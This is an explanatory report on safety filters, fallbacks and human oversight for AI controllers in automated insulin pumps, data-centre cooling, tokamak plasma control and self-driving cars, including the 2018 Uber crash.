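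*AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, by Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, reports the larger and more informative trial, which followed 34 adults and adolescents for five supervised days in a hotel and seven days at home. Their average glucose was 163.8 mg/dL with AIDANET and 177.9 mg/dL with their usual hybrid systems, and low glucose was no more common, judged by the trial's preset margin. Participants went from requesting four meal doses a day to requesting none. Several of the researchers have received support from makers of pumps and sensors. UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* describes another trial, in which children can also request correction doses.

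### Bounding a network that learns its own doses

A learned dosing algorithm could be acceptable if another component limited its doses. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) propose such a component, a safety filter, in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*. They tested it only in simulation, on three virtual adults.

TSODE learns by trial and error which insulin dose works best for each combination of glucose level and trend. Before the pump delivers a dose, a neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes. A filter uses the errors in recent forecasts to set a margin that errors should rarely exceed, then subtracts it from the new forecast. If the average forecast is 150 mg/dL and the margin is 25, the cautious estimate is 125, which passes the filter's threshold of 120. With a margin of 35, the estimate would be 115,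 and the filter would try smaller doses, down to zero. Fixed rules then cap the total active insulin and the doses given late at night.

TSODE kept the virtual adults in range 87.9 percent of the time, more than any of the three methods it was compared with. But glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 6.1 percent of the time on average, and for 9.1 percent in one virtual adult, which is more than two hours a day. Both figures are well above the 1.6 percent in AIDANET's small trial on real people, although the conditions were very different. The virtual adults also ate the same meals at the same times every day, which makes past forecast errors an unusually good guide to future ones.

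The design has two weak points. First, the system bypasses the forecast filter when glucose is high and rising, so that it can respond quickly. A sensor that wrongly showed high and rising glucose would therefore switch off the filter just when the learned doser was proposing a large dose, leaving only the fixed rules in place. Second, when the filter checks how fast glucose is predicted to fall, the published formula adds the margin for error instead of subtracting it, so more uncertainty would make a dose easier to approve. This may be a misprint, but anyone building the filter would need to correct it.

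In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) aim to prove that glucose stays within a chosen range. The proof holds if meals, differences between patients and errors in the estimated state all stay within known limits. Their controller is a set of short formulas with no learned component, so it could serve as the backup for a learned dosing algorithm in a Simplex design. They tested the method only in simulation.

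The pump can't remove insulin, so at the bottom of the range the body's own tendency to raise glucose must outweigh the effect of any insulin still active. In the model, with a normal level of 100 mg/dL and a lower limit of 70, an average body at that limit raises glucose by 0.028 × 30 = 0.84 mg/dL per minute. Insulin lowers it by its strength *X* times 70. Glucose therefore stops falling only if *X* is below 0.84 ÷ 70 = 0.012 per minute, and the controller has to stop insulin early enough for *X* to be that low by the time glucose reaches 70.

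These assumptions do not always hold in everyday life. The outside disturbance in the model can only raise glucose, as a meal does, so the model represents exercise only as a change in the patient's characteristics. The limits on estimation error are set at three standard deviations, which even a working sensor will occasionally exceed and a defective one could exceed for days.

### Updating an approved algorithm

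The safety case for an insulin system depends on clinical evidence for a particular dosing algorithm, and retraining the algorithm weakens that evidence. Insulin systems have no equivalent of the Simplex proof, which still holds after engineers retrain the network.

Under the FDA's system of predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new application for each one. The FDA first finalised its advice for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says a plan should contain the intended modifications,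 the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of the modifications' effects. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

A hypothetical plan might let a manufacturer retrain a dosing network each year on data from more wearers. The plan could keep the network's inputs and maximum dose unchanged, require tests on stored records and virtual patients, and block the release if time with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose. A network that adapted to each wearer overnight would need those tests to run automatically, since no engineer would see the new version before it started dosing.

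These plans suit learned components because they move human oversight to a stage when people have time for it. Their quality depends on the tests, because a retrained network could pass every check in the example and still handle an unusual illness worse than before if the test records didn't include that illness.

### Sensors that read falsely low

On 24 November 2025, the manufacturer Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could show glucose as lower than it was. As of 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide associated with the problem, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA Alert*. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports that the worldwide total had reached 860 injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026, and that the FDA placed the recall in its most serious class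 on 4 February. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected, with about 60 injuries and no deaths in the United States.

The FDA describes harm that results from people's own decisions. Someone who sees a false low reading may eat unnecessary carbohydrates, or skip or delay insulin. The totals don't separate people who dosed by hand from those with automated pumps, so the recall is evidence about the sensors and not about any dosing algorithm. However, an algorithm that received the same false reading would also skip or delay insulin.

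Suppose a sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low and the algorithm's target is 110. The algorithm brings the reading to 110, which leaves the wearer's true glucose at 170. If the sensor reads 150 mg/dL too low, true glucose settles at 260. The display shows 110 in both cases, and the more closely the algorithm holds the reading there, the less sign there is of a fault.

If the sensor is instead stuck at 65, the algorithm stops basal insulin and nothing prompts it to restart. For a wearer who normally needs one unit an hour, three hours without insulin would eventually leave glucose about 150 mg/dL higher than otherwise, using the same correction factor as before. The low-glucose alarm makes this worse, because the natural response is to eat something sugary.

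Each layer has a different chance of noticing:

| Layer | What it could notice |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Little, unless it can test itself, because it reports the wrong value as a normal one |
| Dosing algorithm | That the wearer suddenly seems to need far less insulin, or that glucose isn't rising although insulin has stopped |
| Pump | Nothing, because a command for less insulin is valid |
| Wearer | Thirst, tiredness or other symptoms that don't match the reading, or a different result from a finger-prick test |

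The algorithm may not be able to tell a sensor error from a real change in the wearer's need for insulin, which varies with exercise, illness and the time of day. A finger-prick test is the best check because a blood glucose meter doesn't use the sensor. The FDA advises people to use a meter whenever readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. Without this check, the algorithm, the alarm and the wearer all depend on the same sensor reading, so one error can mislead all three, which is a common-cause failure. Someone who falsified the readings could exploit the same dependence.

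The rule for integrated glucose monitors requires a clinical study before sale in which no sensor reads below 70 mg/dL when true glucose is above 180 mg/dL. It also requires manufacturing controls to ensure that later sensors perform equally well. A defective batch can still get past both safeguards, and its sensors then fail to meet the specification that the evidence for the dosing algorithm assumes.

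Falsely high readings are dangerous sooner than falsely low ones because they can lead to an insulin overdose. Abbott had earlier recalled a small number of Libre 3 sensors that read falsely high. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two reported injuries and no deaths.

Measuring ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, could help detect false lows. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable that continuously measures both glucose and ketones. Abbott (2026) also makes this device. A low glucose reading with rapidly rising ketones would suggest that the reading is wrong or that something else needs attention. But both measurements come from one wearable, so a fault in its electronics or manufacture might affect them together.

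### A safety alarm that stopped the insulin

An insulin pump has to detect a blocked tube, because a blockage leaves the wearer without insulin. On some Tandem Mobi pumps, the blockage alarm went off when nothing was blocked. The pump then suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

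This could happen even when the sensor and the algorithm were both working. Going without insulin is safe only for a limited time, but the designers had treated it as a safe state. Stopping delivery makes sense when glucose is falling, but a sleeping person who misses an alarm might go without insulin for hours. A pump that retried delivery after a suspected blockage, or sounded a progressively louder alarm, might do less harm than one that waited for its wearer to respond.

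### What the wearer oversees, awake and asleep

The wearer of a hybrid system announces meals, responds to alarms, replaces sensors and checks doubtful readings. According to Innolitics, the wearer of an Omnipod 5 can turn the algorithm off by switching to manual mode. The system also has an "activity" setting for exercise, which reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. Tidepool Loop prompts its user to confirm each recommended correction dose. A person can usefully approve individual commands in this way because there are minutes to decide.

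During sleep, most of this oversight disappears. The wearer can't confirm a dose, notice symptoms or enter a finger-prick result, and an alarm works only if it wakes someone. The pump must therefore be able to continue safely by itself. If the Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the pre-programmed basal insulin until readings return, according to Innolitics. When the sensor stops on the iLet, another automated pump, it continues basal insulin based on the wearer's past needs and accepts finger-prick values in place of sensor readings. Innolitics notes that people should use this mode as briefly as possible.

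Some algorithms can only withhold insulin. FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for controllers that suspend and resume delivery at set glucose levels, and in February 2026 the agency cleared a Medtronic algorithm that does this by predicting low glucose, according to Innolitics. Such an algorithm can't cause an overdose by adding insulin, much as the wheelchair's safety monitor can't drive the chair into a wall, but it can leave the wearer without insulin if it acts on a false low reading.

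All these fallbacks respond well to missing data but poorly to incorrect data that look plausible. A wearer who is awake may notice the error. A finger-prick check before bed can catch an existing fault, but not one that starts while the wearer is asleep.

### Insulin that responds to glucose by itself

A safeguard in the insulin itself could work without a sensor or anyone being awake. Nanowerk's *Dual closed-loop insulin system adds chemical safeguard to protect against dangerous overdoses* (2026) reports that researchers in Hong Kong and mainland China tested one in diabetic rats. They mixed insulin with a modified polymer to form particles about 100 nanometres wide, small enough to pass through a pump's tubing. The polymer's positive charge holds the negatively charged insulin. Glucose binds to the polymer and cancels some of that charge, so insulin escapes faster when glucose is high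 and stays bound when it is low.

Above this chemical layer, the team used a conventional feedback controller with a neural network that predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead. They compared the full system with an automated system that used ordinary insulin:

| Share of time | Ordinary insulin | Glucose-responsive insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 92.10% | 98.82% |
| Low glucose | 4.01% | 0.52% |
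| High glucose | 3.89% | 0.65% |

This layer is valuable mainly because, unlike the others, it measures glucose through a chemical reaction in the body, so a defective sensor, a software error or a badly trained network can't distort its measurement. If a falsely high reading made the pump deliver too much insulin, the polymer should hold some of the excess until glucose rose again. The rat results don't show how large an overdose it could absorb, and after a large enough one it would presumably still release too much.

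The protection is weaker when the sensor reads falsely low, because the polymer can release only the insulin that the pump has already delivered. One injection controlled the rats' glucose for 6 to 10 hours, compared with about 3 for ordinary insulin, so the stored insulin might control a person's glucose for part of a night before running out. The researchers have not tested the system in people or established how long the wearable parts last.

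## Data-centre cooling and fusion plasma: AI that sets targets and AI that drives actuators

The wearer of an insulin pump usually has minutes to notice a wrong dose. With other machines, people may have longer or no time at all, depending on how fast the physical process changes and how directly the AI module controls the actuators. Google DeepMind has built systems near both extremes. One cools data centres and large buildings by sending new targets, such as a water temperature, to ordinary controllers every five minutes. The other held a fusion plasma in place by setting the voltages of magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

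### One five-minute cooling cycle

A large cooling plant chills water and pumps it through a building to absorb heat. A rule-based program normally selects which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, the target that the machine's feedback controller maintains. If a chiller's setpoint is 45°F (7°C), its controller adjusts the compressor to hold that temperature. An AI module that changes setpoints replaces some of the rules but leaves the feedback controllers in place.

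Google's first AI module for cooling, in 2016, only made recommendations, and staff carried them out by hand. As Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the operators found this too laborious and asked whether the module could save as much energy without them. The next version acts directly, so the operators supervise it instead of approving each change. Its cycle has five steps:

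1. The system sends readings from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI module discards combinations that break the operators' safety limits or whose effects are too uncertain, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits.
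5. If the settings pass, the local system carries them out.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in more detail. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested it at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each command had 12 parts, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. The module compared about 100,000 possible commands per cycle and had one minute to choose. The building's management system could alter the chosen command before passing it on, so the management system acted as a simple safety filter.

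### Limits on commands and limits on results

Luo and colleagues gave the AI module 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the results. A command limit might keep a chiller's setpoint at or below 42°F. The module can always meet this limit because it excludes higher setpoints from its options. A result limit might keep the water supplied to the building at or below 45°F. The weather and the demand for cooling also affect that temperature, so the module has to predict whether a command will break the limit.

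Ten neural networks make this prediction for the next 15 minutes. The module keeps a command only if

average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit,

where the standard deviation measures how much the ten networks disagree. Suppose they predict a peak of 44.2°F on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5 the command passes, at 44.7, and with a standard deviation of 1 it fails, at 45.2.

The test makes the module cautious in unfamiliar conditions only if the networks' predictions differ there. All ten networks shared the same design and training data, so they could all make the same wrong prediction, which would be a common-cause failure.

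The team found a serious weakness in its early networks. The conventional rules had rarely varied their commands, so networks trained on the plant's old records learned to ignore the commands and predict from the conditions alone. Their average error was low, but they couldn't distinguish good commands from bad ones. The team therefore wrote cause-and-effect checks, such as whether a network predicted higher energy use when too many chillers ran at low demand. The combined score became the main test for deploying a new model.

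The team retrained the networks every day on the latest data. About one command in 20, or roughly 14 a day, was an experiment in which the module tried a promising option with a less certain effect. This was acceptable because the buildings could tolerate small breaches of the result limits and the command limits stayed in force whatever the networks had learned, but it would be reckless in an insulin pump. The AI module met the result limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did. Some limits were so tight that both the module and the rules broke them.

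### Handing control back to the rules

In the two buildings, the conventional rules controlled the plant by default, and the AI module had no effect on it until an operator turned a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the module broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could find no command that met all the limits. The developers and Trane could also disable the module whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to turn the switch again before the module could resume, whereas the pendulum's neural network regained control without anyone's approval.

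Google's data centres have a similar arrangement. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules take over without a sudden change of target for the equipment. These rules are a credible fallback because similar ones ran cooling plants long before the AI module arrived. Returning to them uses some extra energy but rarely creates a new danger.

### How much energy the systems saved

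Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency at Google's data centres grew from 12 percent to around 30 percent in nine months. They measured the improvement against past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain. Google had kept the AI module within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by alternating daily between the AI module and the rules at each site for three months. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each handover. The AI module used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. The team had improved the rules beforehand, so the savings at an average plant might be larger.

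Four years later, these two experiments were still the main public evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) bases its case for commercial cooling on them and notes that they are not a broad, lasting rollout. The experiments show that the division of work is practical, but they are too few to show how often it fails.

### One network for nineteen magnetic coils

Fusion researchers heat gas until it becomes a plasma, in which electrons have separated from their atoms. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, has a vessel 1.5 metres high and coils that can form the plasma into many shapes.

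Engineers normally control such a plasma in several layers. They calculate the coil currents and voltages in advance. Separate feedback loops then correct the plasma's height, its distance from the centre of the ring and the current flowing through it. Another loop estimates the plasma's shape and adjusts the coils. A new shape can require a lot of redesign.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these layers with one neural network. It received 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 19 of the coil currents, as well as the targets researchers had set for the experiment. From these it calculated a voltage for each of the 19 coils. TCV's control loop runs every 100 microseconds, and the network had to finish each calculation within 50.

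The network learned entirely in simulation. The researchers varied the simulated plasma's properties, because they could not know the real ones exactly, and penalised the network heavily when it lost the plasma or exceeded an operating limit. They then ran it on TCV without further training.

The conventional controller still formed the plasma and held it steady at the start of each experiment. In the first test, the network took over after 0.0872 seconds. It raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and reduced the current for a safe shutdown. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, well within the researchers' goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

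The controller has to be fast because any vertical movement of a stretched plasma grows unless the coils correct it. In TCV's most stretched plasma, the growth rate was 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement of 1 millimetre would reach 1 centimetre in about 1.6 milliseconds, or 16 control cycles.

### Protections outside the plasma network

The penalties trained the network to stay within limits such as the maximum coil current, but they did not enforce those limits on the real machine. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that the network is not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. For any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock that automatically shuts the machine down when it exceeds a limit.

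Shutting down a fusion machine is difficult. If the coils lose power, the plasma can hit the wall, and in a powerful machine the resulting forces may damage the structure. Reducing the plasma current gradually is safer but requires a working controller. A fallback must therefore take over an unstable plasma within milliseconds and shut it down gradually, which is much harder than returning a data centre's cooling system to its previous temperature settings.

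Disruptions are also common. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 discharges in an earlier campaign on this Chinese machine ended in a disruption. Uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77 percent of these disruptions.

### Learned plasma control since 2022

The first follow-up work improved the method on TCV. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65 percent better shape accuracy in simulation and at least three times faster training on new tasks, supported by new experiments on the machine. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to an American tokamak. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues,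 2026) reports that researchers had also demonstrated learned magnetic control on three Chinese machines by October 2026. Routine use is still some way off. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with a different kind of neural-network controller, and lists regular operation as future work.

In some later designs, the network controls less. On EXL-50U, one of the Chinese machines, Xing and colleagues used a network to control only the plasma's vertical position for a set period of each discharge, with the conventional controller running before and after. In seven discharges, the network usually kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target. This was about as accurate as the conventional controller had been in the preceding tenth of a second, and the network used less coil voltage.

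The network remained stable in more than ten discharges. Even 11 discharges without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In one discharge, the plasma drifted and oscillated more when its current began to fall. This weakness matters because a safe shutdown also requires reducing the current. The network remained the active controller until its scheduled period ended, whereas a Simplex monitor would have based the handover on the plasma's state instead of a timetable.

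Adishchev and colleagues divided the work the opposite way in a simulation of EAST, another Chinese tokamak. A conventional controller prevents vertical instability, while a network adjusts the other coil currents and the gas supply every millisecond. This leaves the fastest danger to a controller that engineers can analyse. In 58 percent of 1,024 simulated discharges, the network kept the plasma in the intended magnetic configuration to the end. Most failures occurred at high plasma currents. That success rate would be poor for a working machine, but the researchers intend the network for planning discharges offline, where a failure wastes only computing time.

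### AI that plans for SPARC

Planning is also the most developed part of DeepMind's work on SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building to produce more fusion energy than it takes to sustain the plasma. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes a partnership with CFS to simulate the plasma, search for the best operating plans, and study real-time AI control. Google has also invested in CFS.

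When the partnership began, CFS expected to turn SPARC on fully in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). In late August, Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) said operation would start "in coming months", with a simple first plasma before higher-power pulses. In October, Antipov's *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд* (2026) reported plans for a digital twin, a computer model of SPARC that would learn from each pulse and predict the plasma's behaviour before the next one.

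Engineers can reject a bad plan between pulses, but they can't review voltage commands during a pulse. DeepMind also suggests using AI to tune a conventional controller for a particular pulse. A short, readable formula would still control the coils, and engineers could check its new settings before the pulse.

### How much time people have to intervene

The cooling system and the TCV controller differ in almost everything that affects human oversight:

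| | Commercial cooling | TCV plasma |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI module sends | Setpoints and the number of machines to run | Voltages for 19 coils |
| Time between commands | 5 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| What lies between the module and the actuators | A site check and feedback controllers | Power supplies |
| Ordinary control | Can resume at any time | Forms the plasma before the network takes over |
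| What people can do during operation | Review commands and end AI control | Very little |

The TCV network would send three million commands in the time between two cooling commands. A cooling engineer can compare a new setpoint with the one the old rules would have chosen. Luo and colleagues did this regularly and found limits that needed correcting. On TCV, the researchers scored the main test over 0.9 seconds, less time than a slow supervisor needs to press a stop button. They could choose the targets beforehand and study the recordings afterwards, but only an automatic system could have intervened during the test.

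Fusion does not always require AI at the lowest level. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) simulates a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international fusion reactor. Every half second, an AI module adjusts the plasma current, the heating power and the elongation, which is the plasma's height relative to its width. The heating can change by at most 5 megawatts per step, so going from zero to the maximum of 100 takes at least 10 seconds, which would give a supervisor time to notice. The simulation leaves out the fast controller that the coils would still need beneath the AI module.

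Working at a higher level doesn't protect the AI module from false readings. Choi and colleagues added a constant error to the measurement of the plasma's stored energy to test whether the module would bring the false reading back to its target. They consider this the appropriate response, and it shows that the module reacts to its measurements instead of replaying a memorised sequence. With a faulty sensor, however, the same response would move the real plasma away from its target, just as an insulin system with a faulty sensor moves glucose away from its target.

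### Permitted targets that cause harm

Even when commands are slow and the fallback is good, a command can pass every check and still cause harm. The simplest check compares one value with a limit at one moment, but harm can depend on how long the value lasts, what came before it or what else the machine is doing.

Heat in a tokamak is an example of harm that builds up. SPARC will release intense heat onto a small area of its wall, and one way to protect the wall is to keep moving the hot spot. A position that is safe briefly may damage the wall if the hot spot stays there. When heat reaches a thick tile at a constant rate, the surface temperature rises roughly with the square root of time, so a rise of 500 degrees after one second would become 1,000 degrees after four. A limit on the plasma's position would not prevent this damage. The protection layer would need to measure the tile's temperature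 or limit how long the heat stays in one place.

Switching chillers on and off too often can harm them. The AI module could choose to run zero to three chillers, but each had to wait at least two hours between switching on and off. The module therefore had to keep a chiller on unless the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues gave this decision to a separate set of rules.

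Settings that are each acceptable can also be harmful in combination. The cooling plant has one setting for the number of chillers running their compressors and another for the number using cold outdoor air instead. Either setting can reasonably be zero while the other is in use, but if both are zero, the building gets no cooling, so a further rule has to link them. In Choi and colleagues' plasma, raising the current lowers the safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field twists, while raising the elongation increases it. Plasmas with a low safety factor tend to be unstable, so combining the highest permitted current with the lowest permitted elongation is riskier than using either alone.

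Adding such rules can create new problems. Some of the cooling limits contradicted each other, which left the AI module with no permitted command, so it gave up control. This did no harm because the building had a working fallback, but losing control of a plasma with no fallback would be dangerous. A lower layer that tracks past commands and the links between settings also needs more code and is harder to verify than a simple cap.

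A correct rule can depend on an assumption that later changes. In some cases, the AI module set a chiller to 47°F although the limit for the main water supply was 45°F, because it had learned that the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main pipe. A setpoint of 47°F therefore produced a reading of 45°F in the main pipe. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 47°F, and the networks would keep predicting 45°F until they had learned from new data. If the sensor in the main pipe was the faulty one, the water was already too warm, although every reading checked against the limit looked normal.

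## Self-driving cars: the 2018 Uber crash and the safety checks in today's cars

A self-driving car gives people less time to intervene than a cooling plant and more than a fusion plasma. An attentive driver can usually see a hazard a few seconds ahead and brake. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings.

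### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software did all the driving along a mapped 11-mile loop, while an operator behind the wheel had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It was night, but the street lights were on. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The software's label for the woman | What happened |
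|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar detected her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | The software assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | It again assumed she was stationary, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
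| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | The operator began to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where the woman was going. It based each prediction on an object's recent positions and on a goal typical of the object's class. For example, it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman walked steadily across the road, but her classification kept changing, so the software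 kept losing her earlier positions and did not recognise that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had, it could have inferred from a steady track that she was crossing, although it did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately designed the software to delay braking in an emergency, to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then held back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard, or until the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the second began. If the software could still avoid the collision after the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because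 Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The lost second added only about 4 mph to the impact speed, because Uber limited how fast braking could build up. When that second began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to less than 20. But under Uber's limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so without the suppression the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, let braking build up four times as fast and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision.

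### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with a lower safety layer that used a radar and a camera to warn the driver of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists ahead, and braked if the driver did not respond. It was active when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this: the Volvo radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which braking command to follow if both systems sent one. Uber and Volvo had solved both problems by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash.

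Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Sometimes the car avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

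Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system also responded to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the speed of Uber's car. Thatcham Research in Britain provided more independent evidence by driving the same model at the same speed toward a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and that Uber had increased the risk by switching it off without fully replacing it.

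In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so the better outcome depended largely on braking hard at once. A simple safety layer that acts late can still prevent a death if it is allowed to apply the brakes.

### No independent check on the plan

Even with Volvo's system switched on, nothing would have flagged a problem with Uber's plan until the last few seconds. The same software classified the woman, predicted her path, chose the car's path and decided whether there was an emergency. Each step relied on the one before it, so the wrong prediction also delayed the emergency response. An independent checker could have flagged the problem two or three seconds before the impact just by detecting a solid object moving toward the car's lane.

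Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this hazard. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from a limitation it should have anticipated.

Uber later corrected the fault that investigators found by changing the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to expect people to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Leaving Volvo's brakes active also offers some protection against faults that nobody has found yet.

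### A monitoring task that people do badly

The operator was looking down from 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking toward where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

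The Board also found that Uber had given the operator the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are "very poor" at. In research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators, people paid less attention to an automated system the less often it failed. The Uber operator had already completed the loop 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had made the task harder in autumn 2017, when it began sending out each car with one operator instead of two so that it could run more cars. That operator had to both watch the road and record events, jobs previously split between two people. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in the previous year. The car's alarm could not make up for inattention because it sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, and even the practised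 men in the robot-arm experiment by Helander and colleagues needed at least 0.25 seconds to react.

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, which probably helped as much as any of the other changes because it gave everyone more time to react.

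### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's taxis have no one behind the wheel, so any check on their driving has to be automatic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large network that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A slower vision-language model, which relates images to general knowledge, helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A separate on-board "validation layer" checks the proposed paths.

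Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the validation layer as an "AI-based" check of every path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer independent and says it acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

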